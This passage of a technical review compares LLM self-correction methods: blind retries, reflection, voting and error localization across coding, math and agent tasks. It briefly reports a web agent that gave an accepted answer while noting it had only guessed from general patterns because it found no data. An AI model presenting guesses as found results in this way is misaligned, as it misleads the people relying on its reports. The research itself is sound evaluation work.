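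The small effect of the test output is more surprising. Compared with the bare notice, it added nothing at 1.5B, 2.6 points at 3B and 0.8 at 7B, and none of these differences was significant. Verma took the failing inputs from the same tests used for scoring, which if anything should have favoured the arms that included them. İşcan, also working with small coding models, found that the content of test feedback did help, so this result is not settled.

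The first two of eight retries produced about half of the total improvement, and by the seventh almost none was left to gain. A developer who wants to save tokens could therefore stop early, whichever kind of retry they use.

The failed program and the notice always appeared together in Verma's test, so it can't show which of them caused the damage. Ye and colleagues tested the notice alone in a follow-up to their study of Python bugs. With it, gpt-5.4-mini fixed 31% of its failures, compared with 28% for a plain retry. The larger gpt-5.4 fixed 41%, compared with 48%. Neither difference was significant. This makes the failed program the more likely cause in Verma's experiment, although the models and tasks were very different.

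### Anchoring

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, since a model that starts afresh is freer to try another approach. To measure anchoring, Verma compared each attempt's code with the previous attempt's, using a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the text matches in the same order. When the model saw its failed program, near-identical pairs (those scoring above 0.95) were far more common than with blind retries, and average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher.

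Text similarity is a rough measure of anchoring. A one-character change can fix a program, but the result will still count as a near copy. A program that keeps the same flawed method but renames all the variables will look new. The measure shows that models stayed close to what they had written, but not that this is why they failed.

The results with reflection give some evidence for that link. Reflection lowered the retry's similarity to the failed program by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with test output alone, and near-identical retries fell by roughly a third. Of the three arms that saw the failed program, the one with reflection scored highest at 3B and 7B, and all three tied at 1.5B. The other two arms had about the same similarity as each other, so similarity can't explain the differences between their scores.

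Verma also tested three other explanations for the penalty. One was that small models do worse with more code in the prompt. Verma put two solved problems into the prompt before the first attempt, and this made no significant difference. This isn't a very close control, because the added programs were correct and the model saw them on every problem, including the easy ones. A failed program from an unrelated problem, shown only on retries, would have been a better match.

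The uncompressed 1.5B model lost 6.3 points with test output, and the compressed one lost 6.1. This is evidence against a second possible explanation, that compressing the models to run on a home graphics card had damaged their ability to use a longer prompt.

The effect could also have been specific to Qwen, so Verma repeated the test with DeepSeek-Coder, a model from a different company. Showing the model its failed program with a notice lowered the 1.3B version's score by 13.8 points and the 6.7B version's by 4.5 points. Both differences were significant.

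Across all six configurations, the penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma takes this as a sign that anchoring costs less when the first attempt is a better one to build on. But part of the correlation is arithmetic. If A is the accuracy of the first attempt, and the two kinds of retry have recovery rates r₁ and r₂, their final scores differ by

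(1 − A)(r₁ − r₂).

A stronger model has fewer failures to retry, so its penalty shrinks even if r₁ − r₂ stays the same. Dividing each penalty by the share of problems the model failed removes this effect.

| Model | First-attempt score | Penalty over all problems (points) | Penalty over failed problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
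| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6 |

The correlation then falls to about 0.6. The two largest models still have the smallest penalties, so anchoring may well hurt stronger models less. But six configurations, two of which use the same model, are too few to estimate how quickly the penalty shrinks as models get stronger.

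### Why models repeat their mistakes

*Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, studies the copying itself. Gumaan gave six models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, office tasks that required calling software tools, such as a function that looks up a contact. Each task had a prepared wrong call. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call before and after adding a record of the call's failure to the prompt.

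The error message ought to make the call less likely. Instead, its probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan also used a neutral record, in which the tool acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. Writing P for the probability of the failed call, the change splits into two parts:

log P(after failure record) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral record) − log P(before)] + [log P(after failure record) − log P(after neutral record)].

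The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the prompt, and the second is the effect of also stating that it failed. The first accounted for 83% of the increase. Changing the length of the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect.

Gumaan then let a 0.5B model work through 24 tasks on its own. With the usual record of failures in the prompt, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. Deleting the failed call and starting again from a clean prompt raised this to 80%. Gumaan's model ran at temperature zero, so a clean prompt led it back to the same call, which is why the result looks like the opposite of Verma's.

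The same experiment also weakens the case that copying lowers scores. When Gumaan blocked the model from writing any call that had already failed, exact repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. When it was told not to repeat itself, it solved 58%, although the instruction had no clear effect on repeats. Many of this model's failures had nothing to do with repetition, since 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the task needed a tool call. With only 24 tasks, these figures are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that reducing repeats will make a loop solve more tasks.

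### Larger coding models

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compared fresh attempts with small edits by models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. For each edit, a standard debugging technique picked out the lines most often involved in failed tests, and the model rewrote only those lines. Across 177 failed programs from three models, 10.1% of fresh attempts passed all the tests, compared with 4.4% of edits. For a fourth model, the figures were 11.9% and 0.6%.

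In 48.9% of edits, the model wrote back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. The lines were no longer in the prompt, so the model wasn't copying them. The surrounding code alone apparently led it to the same mistake. An edit took about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh program. Sixteen edits therefore used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt, but they solved 6.8% of the programs, compared with 10.1% for the single fresh attempt.

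The typical edit covered only one line, which is much more restrictive than letting a model rewrite a program it can see. Allowing edits of about five lines didn't close the gap, but neither version tests ordinary self-repair.

In the robot-arm study by Aphale and Singh, a 7B model criticised its failed program, then wrote a new one seeing only the criticism and not the old code. It recovered 56.0% of failures, compared with 70.6% for blind retries in the same early set of runs. Hiding the old code therefore didn't make reflection better than blind retries, though the criticism may have carried the old approach into the new program. On one task, a 32B model from the same family recovered 52 of 55 failures with blind retries and the same 52 with standard written instructions, so the task was too easy for that model to be a useful test of whether feedback helps.

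None of these experiments covers the largest current models. DecompGym tested those and found that reflection beat blind retries. Verma used only problems that required one short function, and tried only one wording of the reflection prompt. Reflection might have done better with a different prompt, particularly at 7B, where the arms scored nearly the same.

### Baselines with and without a checker

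Blind retries, as in Verma's experiment, need a checker to pick out the successful attempt. Without one, the usual baseline is majority voting, or self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers to the same question.

The two baselines can give very different results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and its wrong answers are always the same. With three attempts and a perfect checker, its chance of success is about 66%. With a vote, at least two of the three attempts must be right, so the chance is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%, which is lower than with a single attempt. If the model were right 60% of the time, its chance would be 94% with the checker and 65% with the vote. Voting does better when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right one then needs fewer votes to win.

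A loop that uses an answer key to decide what to retry should therefore be compared with blind retries that use the same key. Comparing it with voting would credit reflection with gains that came from the key. If the model judges its own answers, the loop should be compared with voting, because blind retries checked against a key use information that the loop doesn't have.

The quality of the checker matters too. Of the 488 failed programs in Jha's main experiment, 212 passed every test visible to the user and failed only hidden ones. A loop that relied on the visible tests would have accepted all 212 without a retry. Verma's loop used the full scoring tests to detect failures, so its scores, with or without feedback, are higher than we could expect from a deployed loop. Voting can't easily replace a checker in programming, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

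### Reflection against majority voting

Mirzaei compared seven methods against majority voting, and none of the seven had access to the answer key. Two made a single attempt, one reasoning step by step and the other writing a plan first. Three were Self-Refine, Reflexion and a modified Reflexion. In the sixth, the model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and in the seventh, three copies of the model debated. The questions were 150 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Mirzaei tested all seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B and 3B parameters and four of them on a 7B model, for 36 comparisons in total.

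To match token use, Mirzaei had each model answer every question 16 times, then used subsets of those answers to calculate the accuracy and token use of voting with one to 16 answers. Mirzaei could then compare each method's score with the voting score at the same average number of generated tokens, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points.

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. In all ten, a model examined its own work, using the modified Reflexion in four, Self-Refine in three and picking the best of eight in three. Mirzaei corrected for multiple comparisons within each model and question set. With a correction across all 36, only two of the ten remained significant, though these three methods scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

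The modified Reflexion was needed because the original retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong, and the 1.5B model never did. With the original, the 1.5B model scored 74.0% on GSM8K, against 72.0% for the ordinary single attempt, but reflection can't have caused that difference. The 3B model stopped after its first attempt on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. Reported results for a loop like this should include how often it retried.

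Mirzaei's forced version skips the self-judgement and always goes through three rounds of reflecting and retrying.

| Model and questions | One attempt | Forced Reflexion | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
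| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

Forced Reflexion never did better than answering once, despite using roughly four to seven times as many tokens. It was handicapped because the model had to reconsider its right answers as well as its wrong ones, each time after reading that its answer might be wrong. The results are therefore evidence against reflecting on every answer, but they provide little evidence about a loop that can reliably identify which answers to retry.

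Having the model pick the best of eight answers tests its self-judgement more cleanly. Mirzaei compared the model's pick with the most common of the same eight answers. The most common answer beat the model's pick by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B, 5.3 and 17.3 at 3B, and 2.0 and 1.3 at 7B, where the difference was no longer significant. The 1.5B model did worse partly because it picked the first answer about three-quarters of the time. The 7B model usually picked the most common answer, but when it picked a different one and one of the two was right, the most common answer was usually the right one.

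These results call for caution because Mirzaei ran each method once, with one set of prompts, and 150 questions were only enough to reliably detect differences of at least about five or six points. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response also cut off some long MATH-500 solutions. This hurt single answers more than votes, because a vote can still succeed when some of its answers are incomplete. Among the 109 questions for which every method gave a readable answer at 7B, picking the best of eight beat voting by 2.7 points (p = 0.024). On those questions, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

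Testing on mathematics also affects the comparison between self-criticism and voting. A maths answer is right or wrong, so criticism can't partly improve it, as it might an essay. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly. Essays may produce no majority, so voting would be a weaker baseline for self-criticism than it is in maths.

### Retrying with agents

Agents take many steps, so a restart throws away more work than it does on a short programming problem. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested retries on systems in which several agents share a task. They collected 536 failed runs from three of these systems on web tasks, such as finding information or changing something on a site, and gave each run up to three new attempts.

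Blind restarts, which gave the system no information about the failure, fixed 6.9% of the runs. Showing the system its failed answer and asking it to reflect first fixed 4.3%, and using a separate critic fixed 3.7%. Blind restarts did best in all three systems, but no individual difference was significant. This fits the pattern in small coding models, although the reflecting system saw only its final answer and not the steps that led to it, so it had little to learn from or copy.

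All the agents used deepseek-v4-flash at temperature zero, but their runs still varied a great deal. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. Websites can change between runs, and a hosted model may not give the same output each time even at temperature zero. A success on a second try is therefore weak evidence that the system has fixed anything. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. After a blind restart, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but wrote that it had relied on general weather patterns because it couldn't find the data.

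These systems did better when they resumed a failed run partway through with guidance than when they restarted. Luan and colleagues also replayed each run up to a step that looked suspicious, added guidance about the apparent problem, and let the agents continue from there. This fixed 20.1% of failures with a single intervention. Intervening at a random step without that guidance fixed 3.7%, so replaying part of the run was not enough alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the choice of step from the effect of the guidance.

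In their study of Python bugs, Ye and colleagues found no sign that seeing a failed attempt hurt. In the follow-up, gpt-5.4-mini fixed 12.2 percentage points more of its failures with a transcript of its failed attempt than with the bare notice. This was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons. In the main study, plain retries ended without changing any source file 30.9% of the time, often because the agent declared the task finished or ran out of steps. With the transcript, this fell to 13.8%. Among the retries that edited the right file, success rates were similar, at 44.3% and 46.4%. So the transcript seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to make an edit at all. Failing to edit isn't a problem for a model that has to write out a whole function every time.

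An agent's history may also contain useful work that a failed program does not. *PAUSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, retried 223 failed runs with a new plan. When the agent kept its history up to just before its first code edit, it fixed 79 of the problems. When it started over with the same plan and a full budget, it fixed 81 but needed twice as many model calls. The retained history included the agent's investigation but none of its failed edits, so the agent had no faulty code to anchor on.

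The best time to restart depends on how the run is going. For 30 failed runs, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) identified a step at which restarting looked better than continuing. Fresh runs with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for runs continued from that step. But restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points, partly because it abandoned runs that would have succeeded.

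## Measuring error identification

Mirzaei's forced Reflexion did damage by retrying right answers. A loop could avoid this if the model could detect which of its answers were wrong. Detecting an error, locating it, and repairing it are separate abilities, and an experimenter can test them separately by having an oracle perform some of these steps.

### The value of accurate flagging

Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first. A trigger, which may be the model's own judgement or an outside check, then flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones for retry. On retry, the model corrects a share r of the flagged wrong answers (the repair rate) and makes a share h of the flagged right answers wrong (the damage rate).

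Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the loop gains (1 − a)dr. Right answers make up a, so it loses afh. The new accuracy is

a + (1 − a)dr − afh.

The loop has to flag a wrong answer before it can repair it, so the recovery rate is d × r, the detection rate times the repair rate for flagged errors. When d is near zero, as with Mirzaei's smallest model under the original Reflexion, the loop recovers almost no wrong answers, even if r is high.

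If a = 0.8, d = 0.5, r = 0.4, f = 0.1 and h = 0.5, a loop run on 100 questions flags 10 of the 20 wrong answers and repairs 4. It also flags 8 of the 80 right answers and spoils 4, so accuracy stays at 80%. With perfect flagging (d = 1 and f = 0), the same model retries only the 20 wrong answers, repairs 8 and reaches 88%. Either change alone, catching every error or raising no false alarms, would give 84%.

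The loop gains only if

d/f > [a/(1 − a)] × (h/r).

In the example, the right-hand side is 4 × 1.25 = 5, which equals d/f. At a = 0.95, the trigger would have to flag wrong answers at almost 24 times the rate of right ones to break even. A more accurate model needs a more discriminating trigger because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this reasoning to several rounds. If the rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the point where gains equal losses, which is dr/(dr + fh). In the example this is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so a model that started at 90% would fall towards 80%. If right answers never become wrong, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − dr)^t(1 − a), which approaches 100%. Real loops are unlikely to reach that, since the easiest errors are fixed first and the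 repair rate then falls.

The 88% figure also assumes that the r of a loop that flags half its errors applies to the other half. This may be wrong, because the errors a model notices may be easier to repair than the ones it misses. Making the model retry all of its errors would test the assumption.

### Replacing the model's judgement with an oracle

The test starts from stored first attempts, both right and wrong, and has three parts:

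- For noticing, the model gives a verdict on every answer. This measures d and f.
- For repair, the experimenter uses the answer key to send every wrong answer back with a failure notice. This measures r. Sending the right answers back with the same, now false, notice measures h.
- For locating, the model retries each wrong answer from the step it picked as faulty, from the true first faulty step, and from a random step.

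Running the whole loop twice with the same retry prompt, once with the model deciding when to retry and once with the oracle deciding, then shows how much the model's imperfect error detection worsens the results. The baseline for the oracle run is still blind retries with the same oracle.

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 improved on school mathematics problems when an answer key determined which answers to revise, but got worse when the models decided for themselves. On 200 problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On the full set of 1,319 problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key and fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change between right and wrong, it more often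 went from right to wrong.

The drop in accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. Llama-2's accuracy on these problems fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after a prompt to report any serious problems in its answer, but only to 58.0% after a prompt to verify the answer and explain. A test with one prompt therefore measures false alarms for that combination of prompt and model.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave the model information it lacked, the location of its first mistake. The model could then correct many of its answers.

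*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research up to May 2024 and finds no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction did work when the model had a reliable outside check, such as running code, or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of correction data, often more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

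Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually use good feedback but struggled to produce it. They recommended measuring error detection directly instead of inferring it from final scores. They also warned against giving the correction step a tool, such as a search engine, that could have improved the first answer.

### Locating the error

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 53% of the solutions.

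The models became worse at recognising solutions without mistakes when they judged each step separately, and especially when they reasoned about each one. If each check of a sound step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Tyen and colleagues also found that a detector that called every answer wrong would have scored 78 out of 100 on the weighted F1 score, a common measure, because most of the answers were wrong. Reporting d and f separately avoids that problem.

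*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they were also given the correct solution. This suggests that poor detection isn't only due to models being unable to solve the problems themselves.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues cut each PaLM 2 solution off just before its first mistake. The model rewrote the faulty step at a higher temperature, then finished the solution. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. The random choice could also be "no mistake", which meant no retry, so the comparison somewhat overstates the value of knowing the location.

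Even when the model was given the true location of the mistake, retrying spoiled up to 11% of the right answers. Some solutions contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and rewriting the mistake can make the answer wrong. On object tracking, the model fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. With these figures as dr and fh in the formula, a model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Each task had only 45 right answers, so the 6.7% comes from three solutions.

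Tyen and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the oracle's true error locations with false ones. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once about 60–70% of the locations were correct. A small classifier they trained to find mistakes got between 6% and 38% right, well below that threshold. This kind of test gives developers an accuracy target for a detector before they build one.

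Telling a model where its mistake is doesn't always help this much. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), models corrected 16.9% of their errors when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when a detector pointed to a step, and 19.9% when it pointed to particular words. Marking the true errors helped only slightly more. These models could see the whole failed answer, whereas Tyen and colleagues removed everything from the mistake onwards, so anchoring on that answer may explain part of the difference.

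Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models find their own faulty steps. Their method, Thought-ICS, makes a model write one numbered step at a time. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step and continues from just before it, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the answer key determined which answers to retry, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points.

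Thought-ICS, in which the model locates an error by step number, corrected 34% more wrong answers than a version in which the model quoted the faulty passage from ordinary text. But 27% of the quotations were unusable, often because they didn't match the text, compared with 1% of the step numbers. When both versions gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters picked a point after the first error 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% of the time without them. Smaller models showed no clear benefit from numbered steps. Much of the advantage of Thought-ICS therefore seems to come from step numbers being easier to report than exact quotations.

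Retries succeeded 2.7 times as often when the retained steps came before the first error. A panel of three Claude models labeled that error, and all three agreed in 68% of cases. This comparison may exaggerate the value of locating the error correctly, because a model may find errors more easily on problems it can also solve more easily. A high share of error-free starting points can also be misleading, because a model that always placed the error at step 1 would never keep an error but would be doing a blind retry. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the locations chosen by the larger models clustered around the panel's.

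A random starting point is a better control. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, used one while training models to solve problems. After a failed attempt, the model practised new endings from either the step it blamed or a random step. On programming problems, training from blamed steps was two to three times faster than training from random steps, and random steps did no better than ordinary training. But about half of the blamed steps came after the first error, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of four new endings succeeded 16.3% of the time from those steps, compared with 28.7% from the other blamed steps.

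### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may be able to recognise an error but fail to do so in its own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

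1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This percentage is the relative drop in correction rate from the user's errors to the model's own, so a model that corrected 10% of the user's errors and 3% of its own would have a blind spot of 70%, even though the rates differ by only seven percentage points. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

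Inserting these errors let Tsui compare identical mistakes. For errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, moving the error into a user's message led to a correction in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. That range is a better guide to how many extra errors a loop might catch this way. Many loops already paste the failed answer into a new message, so they may already have this benefit.

The two conditions also differed in that the model began a new reply when the error was in the user's message, but was partway through one in the other condition. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who seemed to have made the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also found that relabelling the source of an error affected whether models flagged it. Its experiment supplied the location of the error and used only wrong statements, so it could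 not measure how often the new label would lead a model to "correct" a true one. "Wait" might also make a model doubt a correct answer.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let seven models begin a solution, changed something in it, such as a decimal place, and had the model continue. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, still solved 89.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% without the change. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest model, Command R7B, from 88.0% to 10.8%. Tsui found broadly similar results and emphasises how often ordinary models fail to recover, but Silver and colleagues are more optimistic, emphasising that these models can recover at all.

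### Does better detection predict better correction?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, concludes that it does not. Li gave each of three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their 346 wrong answers. In separate prompts, the models judged whether each answer was correct, tried to check and correct it, and tried again with a hint about where the error was.

| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Errors noticed | Errors corrected without a hint | Errors corrected with a hint |
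|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude noticed far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 but corrected slightly more. The correction prompt was to check the work and fix any errors, whatever the earlier verdict, so Claude could correct an answer that it had just called right. In a loop that retries only flagged answers, Claude could have corrected at most 15. Li also didn't test the models on correct answers, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5's 82% reflects good judgement or a habit of calling most answers wrong.

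DeepSeek did better with hints than without them, although Li reports that hints hurt all three models. The models wrote the hints themselves, and Li did not measure how often the hints pointed to the right step, so the result is not evidence against giving a model the correct location of its error. It is also unclear whether stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, as Li proposes, because DeepSeek's rate is based on 30 errors and its 95% interval of 6–35% includes the other two models' rates.

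Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors, and cites as evidence that DeepSeek classified 44% of its errors as misreadings of the problem, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as miscalculations. Those percentages can't come from all 30 errors, but they would fit 4, 3 and 2 out of 9. All three models were also old by January 2026, so the study is more useful as a design to improve on than as a guide to current systems.

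Detection did matter when researchers connected the verdict to the retry. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 trivia questions. The model changed 85.3% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 17.3% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but its confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. Noticing an error led the model to try another answer but did not help it know the right one.

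The same paper also shows that a model can be better than another at noticing its errors but worse at fixing them. Qwen noticed 49.6% of its errors, compared with 30.8% for the larger Gemma 3 27B. When Qwen changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27% of the time, compared with about 34% for Gemma. Their final gains were similar, at 4.7 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. A model can't easily work out a trivia fact it doesn't know, and Qwen's combined rates imply that it fixed only about 22% of the errors it flagged. At that rate, even perfect flagging would have raised its score only from 63.2% to about 68%.

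The Thought-ICS experiments allow a comparison across more models. To judge an answer, the model wrote questions about its solution, answered them without looking at the solution, and then gave a verdict. The table shows these verdicts alongside the gains from two loops, one triggered by the model's verdicts and one by the answer key. The gains with the answer key come from adding up the results on the six question sets.

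| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Gain with own verdicts (points) | Gain with answer key (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 24% | 3.1 | 29.1 |
| Llama 8B | 76% | 32% | 1.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama 70B | 43% | 7% | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 35% | 10% | 1.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 52% | 10% | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 46% | 8% | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 9% | 8.1 | 21.5 |
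| GPT-OSS 120B | 85% | 4% | 12.0 | 18.5 |

Llama 8B flagged nearly as many of its errors as GPT-OSS 20B did, but it also flagged a third of its right answers and gained far less. Across the eight models, gains have a correlation of 0.75 with the share of wrong answers flagged, and 0.93 with that share minus the share of right answers flagged. The two GPT-OSS models account for almost all of this, and the other six show no clear pattern.

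The gains with the key can include lucky guesses as well as repairs. Of the 157 answers that Llama 3B corrected, 105 were on multiple-choice questions, where having up to ten tries and stopping when the key marks an answer correct would help even a model that was guessing. The experiment had no arm with blind retries and the same key.

The best result with self-judgement has a similar problem. When Samanta and colleagues passed the text of the check to the retry, GPT-OSS 120B's gain rose from 12.0 to 22.2 points, and its score on AIME competition problems went from 28% to 83%. They had turned off the model's usual reasoning before answering, and its first answers averaged about 530 tokens, while the checks used about 10,200. The checks may have worked as a second, much longer attempt at the problem, whose results the retry could copy.

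False alarms also became more common in later rounds. Correct answers that passed the check left the loop, so the correct answers that remained were ones the model had already flagged as wrong. A false-alarm rate measured in the first round will therefore underestimate the rate in later rounds.

*BiVerify* (2026), which checks mathematical solutions in two directions, reports much better results than these. Its method corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 correct ones wrong. The table compares it with the two other loops in which models judged their own answers, using rates calculated from the published results. The last column shows the starting accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out.

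| Loop | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiVerify, mathematics | 45.6% → 65.7% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 58.5% → 63.2% | 14% | 2% | 88% |
| Thought-ICS, average of eight models | 51% → 54% | 11% | 4% | 73% |

The Thought-ICS row uses a simpler check, in which the model reviews its solution directly. The three loops used different models, questions and numbers of attempts, so the table can't be used to rank them. All three started from fairly low accuracy, so there were many errors to fix and few right answers to lose. If each loop kept the same rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones, it would lower the score of a model that started at 95%.

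## Comparing kinds of written reflection

After a loop flags an answer as wrong, the model can write anything from a few keywords about its mistake to a complete new solution. Renze and Guven compared these options across nine models in May 2024. The Self-Refine and Reflexion papers had already included simpler tests called ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much the score falls.

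### Ablations in the Self-Refine and Reflexion papers

Madaan and colleagues compared three versions of Self-Refine. In the standard version, the model wrote specific feedback, such as that a program should avoid repeating calculations inside a loop. In the second, it wrote generic feedback, such as that the program should be more efficient. In the third, it revised its work without writing any feedback.

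| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The score for the programming task is the percentage of programs that the model sped up. ChatGPT scored 23.9% in a single attempt. Revising without feedback added 0.9 points, generic feedback another 1.2, and specific feedback another 1.5, so the specific content provided less than half of the total gain. The other two scores are harder to divide this way because they come from preference judgements, which depend on what the judges compared each text with. The zero for sentiment reversal without feedback is suspicious, because the prompt may no longer have made clear what the model should change.

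Madaan and colleagues also had ChatGPT produce four outputs without feedback, and human judges preferred the Self-Refine output to all four. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come only from extra attempts, though the feedback prompt may also have made the judges' preferences clearer to the model.

In a manual examination of 70 outputs, 61% of the failures were attributed to feedback that proposed the wrong fix, 33% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% to a poor revision. But the feedback was also partly wrong in 33% of the successes.

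Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation of Reflexion on 100 HotPotQA questions, giving the model the relevant Wikipedia text so that it only had to reason. Showing the model its last attempt and a reflection on it raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing it the attempt alone. This comparison controls for the effect of seeing the failed attempt, but it cannot separate the effects of explanation and advice because the reflection combined them. The gain was also only eight questions.

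In the Reflexion paper's Rust ablation, reflecting without tests did worse than answering once. The paper suggests that the model couldn't tell when its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. Starchat-beta, a weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

### Eight kinds of retry

Renze and Guven took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of ten exams, covering subjects such as law, medicine, mathematics and common sense. Nine models answered all 1,000 questions at temperature zero. For each wrong answer, the model then saw the question, its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote five things:

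- an explanation of why it had gone wrong
- keywords describing the type of error
- a new step-by-step solution
- instructions for solving this problem
- general advice for similar problems

A program replaced the letters and wording of the answer options with "[REDACTED]". The model then answered the question again with one of the five texts in its prompt. In the retry arm, it received only a failure notice. The composite arm combined all six, and the unredacted arm left the answers in the same material.

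GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong at first. The table converts its published scores into recovery rates.

| What GPT-4 received | Questions recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry (notice only) | 41 | 19% |
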